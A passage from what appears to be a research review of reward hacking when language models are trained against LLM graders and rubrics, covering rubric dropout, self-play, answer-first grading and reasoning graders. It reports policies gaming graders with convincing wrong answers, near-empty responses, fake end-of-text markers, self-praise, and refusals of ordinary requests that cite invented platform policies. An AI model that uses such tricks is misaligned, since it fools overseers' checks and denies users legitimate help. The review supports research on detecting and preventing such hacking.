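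The incentive to meet criteria without improving the answer was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it.

Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness more than 17 points below where it started. The paper's own method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, did no better on this measure (36.8). So the weighted sum is part of the cause, and the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could easily account for some of the rest.

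### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Checking answers with three frontier models at every stage is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs the rubric but no grader. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from the answers it would write if it could see the rubric.

They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The policy then computes how probable each answer is, first with the rubric in view and then with only the question. The gap is

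$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\,\ell_{\text{question}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of a sampled answer $o$. If the tokens average −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A value near zero means that the policy already writes, unprompted, much as it would with the rubric in front of it. When training starts to reward shortcuts, ordinary answers stop moving towards the rubric-guided ones and the gap stops closing.

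This works only if the rubric-guided answers are good and stay good. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reference panel gave them an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for ordinary answers. Even before training, the model scored 0.75 when it could see the criteria, which is higher than it scored at any point in training without them.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training score peaked at or near the last step every time, so it gave no signal to stop early. Across three policy sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap peaked would have been slightly better than stopping where the training score peaked, losing at most 0.13 points of panel score rather than 0.45 to 1.81.

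The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is at fault. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the run, yet rubric-free graders preferred the original model to the trained policy.

### Watching training with two graders

Yang and colleagues used a simpler warning system. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, both graded the policy on prompts from outside the training set. These prompts came from HealthBench-Hard for policies trained on medical questions, and from ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, for those trained on science questions.

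For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on HealthBench-Hard, the reference score and the score from GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72 per cent. On ResearchQA, the reference score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues put no weight on the size of the gap between 31 and 72 per cent, because much of it might only mean that one grader is stricter. The important result is that the curves diverge. If the reference grader always gave 5 points too few and the training grader always gave 30 too many, both curves would follow true quality at a constant distance, so they would rise and fall together. If one falls while the other rises, the error of at least one grader is changing.

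The test alone cannot show which grader that is. If a reference grader consistently penalised long, heavily formatted answers, its scores could fall as such answers became more common, even if the answers stayed equally useful. This is plausible because the 2026 graders that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the answers too. Late in the science run, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit. Truncation may explain part of the drop on ResearchQA, but the reference grader's low scores probably reflect bad answers rather than its own preferences.

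### Dropping criteria at random

If the trouble is that the same criteria earn a reward at every step, one remedy is to keep changing them. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three:

$$\tilde R(y; m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each criterion that counts at this step and a 0 for each one left out. The grader still marks the full rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

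All the answers to a prompt share one mask because GRPO compares them with each other. With separate masks, one answer might be scored only on criteria it meets and another only on criteria it misses, so a weaker answer could score higher by chance. A shared mask also gives every answer the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

On average, dropout leaves the direction of the update alone and only adds noise. Before GRPO's division, the variance it adds to an answer's advantage is

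$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead over the group on criterion $k$. Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion of weight 3, and another leads by a full point on three criteria of weight 1. Each has a total lead of 3. With half the criteria dropped, the variance is 2.25 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion thus gives a less reliable signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and not as an established mechanism.

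The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in.

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard: none / 30% / 50% dropped | ResearchQA: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Runs peaked at about the same score with and without dropout, but scores then fell more slowly with it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. A developer who could afford a reference grader and stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered.

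Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4B medical policy with 50 per cent dropout, and the second run averaged 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erases the gain. Still, at least one dropout rate beat no dropout in each of the six combinations of model size and subject. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports similar gains for a 4B policy trained with GPT-4.1 mini as grader. Dropout improved its scores late in training by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks, one of them a multiple-choice science test.

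Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all reward a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The largest gain depends on the poor second run, though, and ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs.

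Xia and colleagues favour balancing the rubric over dropping criteria from it. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and found that scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily as the total score rose. The policy was improving on heavily weighted qualities by doing worse on a lightly weighted one. Their method computes a separate advantage for each quality and averages them equally. It beat the better dropout setting by 1.4 to 4.8 points on the chat and science benchmarks and roughly matched it in medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

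### Better criteria for the best answers

Dropout uses the rubric's existing criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead improve the criteria, focusing on those that separate excellent answers from very good ones.

Their reason comes from the policy that training would ideally reach. If training maximises the score $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

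$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the probability. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of answers goes from 10 per cent of the policy's output to 63 per cent. Scoring mistakes among the highest-scoring answers therefore affect most of what the policy writes, while mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter because the policy rarely writes them.

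The best answers often tie under a rubric because they meet the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues collect answers from strong models, score them with the current rubric, and use GPT-4.1 to find what distinguishes the top two and add or refine a criterion accordingly. They then repeat this with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for stating that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had mentioned.

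Researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions and compared its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B. The win rate was 21.7 per cent with the initial rubrics, 26.5 per cent after refining them with one comparison of two very good answers, and 34.4 per cent after four comparisons that used answers from a wider range of models. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, so part of this gain may come from closer agreement with GPT-4.1. The score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose from 30.0 to 35.1.

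With refined rubrics, the share of pairs of strong answers that the rubric ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3 per cent to between 47.9 and 49.2 per cent. Ties count as errors, so a share below 50 per cent does not mean that the rubric did worse than a coin toss. Among weaker answers, the share was already 66.2 per cent and rose by only a few points. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

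Refinement, unlike dropout, raised the best score a policy reached, but it needs strong models and several extra comparisons per prompt. It may also worsen the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The most common change to the health rubrics, making up 16.7 per cent of changes, was to require the answer to state something explicitly, while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6 per cent.

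## Answers that convince the grader without being correct

Many graders get only a question and an answer, with no rubric listing what to look for, and have to decide whether the answer is correct. A grader that doesn't solve the problem itself can only judge whether the answer looks right. A policy can then raise its score by making its wrong answers more plausible, without getting more answers right.

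An LLM grader can identify a mistake in an answer and still score the answer too highly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM graders' marks with experts' marks on mathematics solutions written by people. The LLM graders tended to be lenient when a solution took a plausible approach or reached the right answer. In two of the cases it describes, the grader identified the student's key error and still gave too many marks.

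### Self-play on school mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained language models on their own verdicts, a form of self-play. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs made up of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

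Zhou measured accuracy by comparing each final answer with the known solution. This check never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward. On the 1,319 test questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 72 per cent of its own answers before self-play and 94 per cent after it, averaged over three runs. The share of answers that were correct went from 21 to 20 per cent.

The model was already a poor judge of its own work before any self-play, when its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by 51 points. Training widened that gap to 74 points. A control run suggests the verdicts caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap hardly moved and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

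Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by telling the model to return a short structured record with no reasoning beforehand. When Qwen3 models could reason first, they started at 76 to 88 per cent accuracy, and the gap after self-play was only 9 to 13 points. The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and grader, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

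### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (its false positive rate) and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can be at most 0.80. Zhou measured 0.74, so self-play had brought the gap close to its maximum.

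This bound can't be falsified in this form, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because no grader can accept more than 100% of the answers. It is still informative to see how close training comes to the bound. The table uses accuracy before self-play, as Zhou does, which works because accuracy hardly changed.

| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
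| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could convince the grader. The risk is greatest on problems near the limit of the policy's ability, which are also the problems where a developer most wants training to help.

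### Other graders accept the same errors

Zhou had models that had not taken part in the training grade the answers from before and after self-play, since an unrelated grader might catch errors that a model misses when it grades its own answers.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
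| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the strict panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers after self-play.

If the three panel members made their mistakes independently, they would all accept a wrong answer about 47 per cent of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They actually did so 55 per cent of the time, barely better than Llama alone. Zhou attributes this to all three responding to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer only has to look more plausible to win unanimous approval. Self-play made more answers look plausible enough. After it, the panel unanimously accepted 255 answers that replaced ones it had not unanimously accepted, including 117 that replaced answers no member had accepted.

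Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent.

Zhou cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can also teach a model to mislead the raters.

### What a convincing error looks like

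Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with GRPO when the grader was a separate, fixed model rather than the model being trained. The policies (the models being trained) were small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the graders answered yes or no without reasoning first. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, no policy's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 points. The share of answers accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one, a 3-billion-parameter grader went from accepting 57 per cent of the smaller policy's answers to 91 per cent, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

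When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the grader had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so we can infer little about the grader from its flat accuracy.

In one of the accepted answers, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

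Most of the errors were less simple. Of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 followed a wrong plan, such as leaving out a step, while 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. These answers were fluent and confident, without padding. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers that the grader accepted were shorter than those it rejected, for example 124 tokens against 146. Zhou also found that accepted errors became shorter after self-play with Qwen3, but with Gemma, answers grew longer in the three runs where the pass rate rose. Tracking answer length might have given a warning in those three runs, but a policy can learn to write convincing errors without writing more.

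### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the grader to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the grader write down its own answer before using the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The grader could still see the policy's answer throughout, but its false positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent. Its own answer was correct 97 per cent of the time.

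That test used a subset of 128 questions, so 0.012 corresponds to about one wrong answer. A larger test, on all 1,319 questions, supports the result. Zhou had the same model solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the model's own. The model accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers and 97 per cent of the correct ones.

This works because a plausible explanation no longer earns anything. A wrong answer passes only if the grader independently arrives at the same wrong answer, so the false positive rate cannot exceed the grader's own error rate:

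$$f \le 1 - \text{grader's accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked alone, which puts the limit at 0.07. The measured 0.012 is well below that because two wrong solutions often disagree. The 0.719 from the earlier instruction is ten times the limit. A grader that had solved the problems on its own could not have accepted so many wrong answers, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its verdicts.

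Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps, but being able to reason before answering probably matters too. The same 4-billion-parameter model was right only 21 per cent of the time when it had to answer without reasoning, so a grader that commits to the right answer 97 per cent of the time must be working the problem out first. Reasoning alone is not enough, though, because when Liu and colleagues trained policies against an unmodified Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring, the scores it gave rose quickly while those from a reference grader showed only limited improvement.

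The remedy also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a grader that solved each problem blind, the grader accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

### Where the remedy cannot apply

Having the grader answer the problem first helps only if the grader can solve it. In a programming experiment, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter grader slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong, but it helped every larger grader that Zhou tested. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which also has the grader answer first and uses that answer as a reference, warns that a grader confident in a wrong answer will penalise a policy for a correct one.

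Grading by matching answers also requires a question with a definite answer. Two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence, and the same is true of most advice, summaries and stories. If the grader wrote its own essay first, it could not check whether the policy's essay was "the same". Scoring the two on similarity would reward the policy for imitating the grader, and graders may already favour text that resembles their own.

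Zhou suggests that a grader could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading an open-ended answer, but leaves this for future work. This would stop the grader from adjusting its standards to suit the answer, but a policy could still learn to satisfy the criteria without writing a better answer, as policies trained on fixed rubrics have done.

### Selecting and revising without training

A grader can favour convincing wrong answers even if nobody trains a model on its scores. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system keeps one that the grader scores highest. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and grade them itself, then ran hidden tests on the programs.

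The grader's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points when there was one program per problem, and by 59 points when the grader chose from 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent, probably because the model could solve some problems almost every time and others almost never, so choosing well could make little difference.

Suppose a grader accepts 20 per cent of wrong programs, and the policy cannot solve a particular problem. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the policy's attempts rises with the number of attempts, and with 16 attempts it is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97 per cent.

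Selection changes the system's output only modestly by the usual measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound on the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones:

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, this distance is about 1.8. Wahi argues that a small distance does not make a method safe, because answers that exploit the grader may already be common in the model's ordinary output. That was the case here, where the grader accepted about 45 per cent of wrong programs before any selection.

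A system that rewrites its own prompts can also learn to convince the grader without being correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that changed a prompt so that every explanation began with fixed text full of technical terms that the grader scored highly. According to Wahi, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone could have seen what had happened by reading the new prompt, which is not possible with a change to a model's weights.

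In an earlier study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started from 23 college application essays written by people. Five times in a row, one copy of a model scored each essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy revised it. This process used neither selection nor a lasting change to the prompt. Three human annotators scored every version on the same rubric without seeing the others.

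When GPT-3.5 was both writer and grader, the grader's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both sets of scores improved steadily. The grader's feedback on one essay, about leading a school speaking team, was that it needed deeper reflection. The next version changed little except to add two sentences on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership, ending with "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The depth score rose from 7 to 9.

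The inflation depended on how much of the conversation the models saw. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the grader's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect, and the human scores rose over its later revisions.

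These models are old, and grading each essay on its own seems to have been enough to avoid the problem. That would not have helped with Zhou's self-play, where the grader already judged each answer on its own and still accepted the errors.

### Nearly empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions with known answers. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response matched the answer. During one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94 per cent of the trained model's responses consisted only of the same short heading, of the kind that introduces a line of reasoning. The grader rated about 90 per cent of the trained model's responses correct.

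A length penalty would have encouraged this. The problem also affected more than one grader. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and generic opening phrases, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 81 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 15 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 12 per cent.

To fix this, they took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on the combined set. It accepted the empty responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average, and 2.9 per cent in the worst case, though none of the ten had appeared in the added examples. It agreed with human judgements about as well as a grader trained without those examples.

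The added examples account for only part of the improvement. The same model accepted 12.6 per cent of the empty responses before any of this training, and 1.1 per cent after training on the ordinary examples alone. The added examples made more difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. All of these tests used fixed responses, and a policy trained against the repaired grader might find other responses that the grader wrongly accepts.

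A grader can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has been given the correct one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt. On GSM8K, the share of these empty responses that the 72-billion-parameter grader accepted fell from 88 per cent to zero. On a set of open-domain reasoning questions, it fell only from 62 per cent to 50, so the explanation may hold mainly for mathematics.

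If that explanation is right, solving the problem first caused the failure here, although it was part of the solution in Zhou's experiments. The results differ because of what the grader compares. Zhou's rule accepts a response only if its final answer matches the grader's, so it rejects an empty response, which has no final answer.

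## Whether larger, reasoning or debating graders prevent it

The obvious response to a policy that exploits a grader's mistakes is to use a grader that makes fewer of them. Having the grader commit to its own answer first reduces mistakes, but only on questions with a definite answer. For other tasks, a developer can use a larger grader, let the grader reason before it scores, or have a second model point out flaws.

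Liu and colleagues tested larger graders and reasoning graders under conditions that favoured the graders. Their reference grader, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave about 164,000 answers to general prompts a score from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, then used those models as graders to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reference grader evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The training graders had therefore learned the standard the reference grader would later apply, an advantage graders of open-ended writing seldom have. Liu and colleagues also instructed the training graders to give a very poor score to any answer crafted to win a high one, because such answers had appeared in preliminary runs.

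### Larger graders

The first set of graders gave scores without reasoning first. Every policy trained against one of them ended up severely reward hacking. Policies trained against larger graders generally peaked higher and began to decline later, but they still declined even when the grader had 14 billion parameters.

Two additions to the 14B grader did not help either. Liu and colleagues tried penalising the Llama policy for drifting from the original model, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and it hacked the grader every time. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the grader's agreement with the reference slightly, from 87.8 to 89.7 (0 is chance and 100 is perfect), but the policies still hacked it. The grader used the rubric only as guidance for one overall score. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger grader reduces exploitation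 when graders mark each criterion separately, though it cannot correct a faulty rubric.

Wang's experiments on school mathematics allow a comparison across families of graders, again without reasoning. Wang measured how much of a grader's initial resistance to wrong answers the policy had overcome:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts before training, and FPR is the share it accepts later. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47 per cent later, a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, so $h$ is 0.37. The table gives $h$ for the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy over steps 101 to 150.

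| Grader family | 1–1.5B | 3B | 7–8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 | – | 0.85 |

The larger grader in each family was more robust, but the 7B OLMo grader was slightly less robust than the 3B models from the other two families. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a grader.

Wang's results suggest that the grader's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. A 3B grader paired with the 0.5B policy had a larger lead than a 7B grader paired with a 1.5B policy, yet the 3B grader's policy reached an $h$ of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects properly.

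### Graders that reason first

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning graders in two stages. The graders first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the reference grader's. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B versions received almost the maximum score from their own grader, and this time the reference grader's scores for them rose as well.

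That result depended on the grader's size, how it was trained and how much it reasoned. With a 1.7B reasoning grader, the policies still eventually got worse, but less severely than with a non-reasoning grader of the same size. Graders that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the reference, led to the usual hacking. An 8B grader that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to worse hacking than one that wrote about 200, and one that wrote nearly 1,000 worked best of the three.

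So far, the experiment looks like a success for reasoning graders. But the reference scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which looks more like a model discovering a trick than gradually learning a skill.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning grader and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, claiming that a platform policy prohibited them. It then marked the answer as finished, praised the refusal as correct, and wrote out an invented policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. In one case, the reference grader accepted the invented policy as real in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial, and gave the answer a 9.

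The refusals were useless to the user. Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading prompt several times, eventually adding rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

### A second grader can accept the same bad answers

The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy's training did not involve GPT-4.1, used different prompts, and scored each answer on its own. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained against an 8B reasoning grader that chose between pairs of answers. All scores are adjusted with style control, the statistical correction for length and layout.

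| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise grader | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, single-score grader | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 thus appeared to write better than Gemini 2.5. Style control did little to prevent this. It lowered the pairwise policy's score on hard prompts from 97.2 to 86.2 per cent but raised the other policy's creative-writing score from 85.6 to 89.6 per cent.

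The pairwise policy used a different strategy. It answered the request but added false end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise and invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which counted against the other answer. For hard prompts, the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. This did not prevent the high score, probably because the verdict does not depend on whether the policy's answer matches GPT-4.1's, whereas in Zhou's mathematics experiments it depends on such a match.

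These results weaken any check that relies on a second LLM grader. A falling reference score is a useful warning, but the score can rise either because the policy has improved or because it has found answers that fool both graders. A developer who tracked only the two scores in this experiment would have concluded that training had gone very well.

The training graders had copied the reference grader's reasoning, which is probably why the reference was so vulnerable: a policy that learned to exploit them was likely learning to exploit it too. This cannot explain the result with GPT-4.1, although OpenAI made both models and they may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default grader, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to track. A rerun with Gemini would help show whether a grader from another developer is a safer check. The policies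 trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not score as well on the benchmark, so not every policy that exploits its training grader transfers this well to a new one.

### Why agreement on a fixed test set is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a grader by how often it agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed set of answers. That agreement rate would have been misleading in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

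| Grader | Agreement with reference | Reference score of its policies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the reference | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the reference | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |

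The two 4B graders differ by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained against them got very different reference scores. A high reference score also did not mean good answers, so agreement predicted neither the reference score nor the quality of the writing.

Part of the explanation is that a fixed test set contains ordinary models' answers, while training searches for answers that the grader overrates. Suppose a grader scores one kind of answer far too highly, and that kind makes up one in a thousand answers in the test set. Correcting the fault would hardly change the grader's agreement. But if the model being trained ever writes such an answer, training can make it the norm. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples, and probably none of them was a refusal based on an invented policy.

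A grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two graders, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three standard test sets. They trained the same Qwen3-8B policy against each grader. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

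The graders differed in the reasons they gave for correct verdicts. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a grader picks the better of two replies because it uses bullet points, not because it is kind. The verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained on it learns to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the test sets, 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the exact rates depend on one model's judgments.

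This comparison alone does not prove that the bad reasons caused the collapse, because two graders can differ in many other ways. A second experiment makes that explanation more believable. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. When they rewarded it only if the reasons matched too, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and the share fell to 29.2 per cent. Policies trained against graders that had been rewarded for matching reasons did better in every area tested.

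Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a grader separates the answers within a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared marking each rubric criterion true or false with scoring it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the grader, the 0-to-10 scale made verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested, yet it produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker 3B grader, the scale produced the better policy in only three of eight.

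This is probably because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with the same score, and the 0–10 scale reduced ties in every setting. Most of the gains were small, such as from 0.158 to 0.164 on HealthBench, though one reached 0.032 on ResearchQA. Zhang and colleagues also measured usefulness with gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled. Zhang and colleagues' runs may well be free of such tricks, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

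In other respects, accuracy and usefulness went together in this study. Grading all the criteria in one call instead of separately made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Having the grader give its verdict before its explanation was usually best for both accuracy and the resulting policy.

Two other studies suggest that fixed tests have some value. In Wang's experiments, graders that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be hacked less (rank correlation −0.69 with $h$, with a wide margin of error). In one exception, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B started out almost equally good at judging the 1.5B policy's answers, but $h$ reached 0.98 with Qwen and 0.80 with Llama.

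*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a small classifier, which reads the internal activations of a 1.7B model, with an 8B grader that writes out its verdicts. The classifier was more accurate on a fixed set of science answers (macro-F1 of 0.835 against 0.609), and the policy trained with it had a higher rubric score (0.643 against 0.594). The 8B grader took 10.7 times as long to grade.

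### How trained graders age

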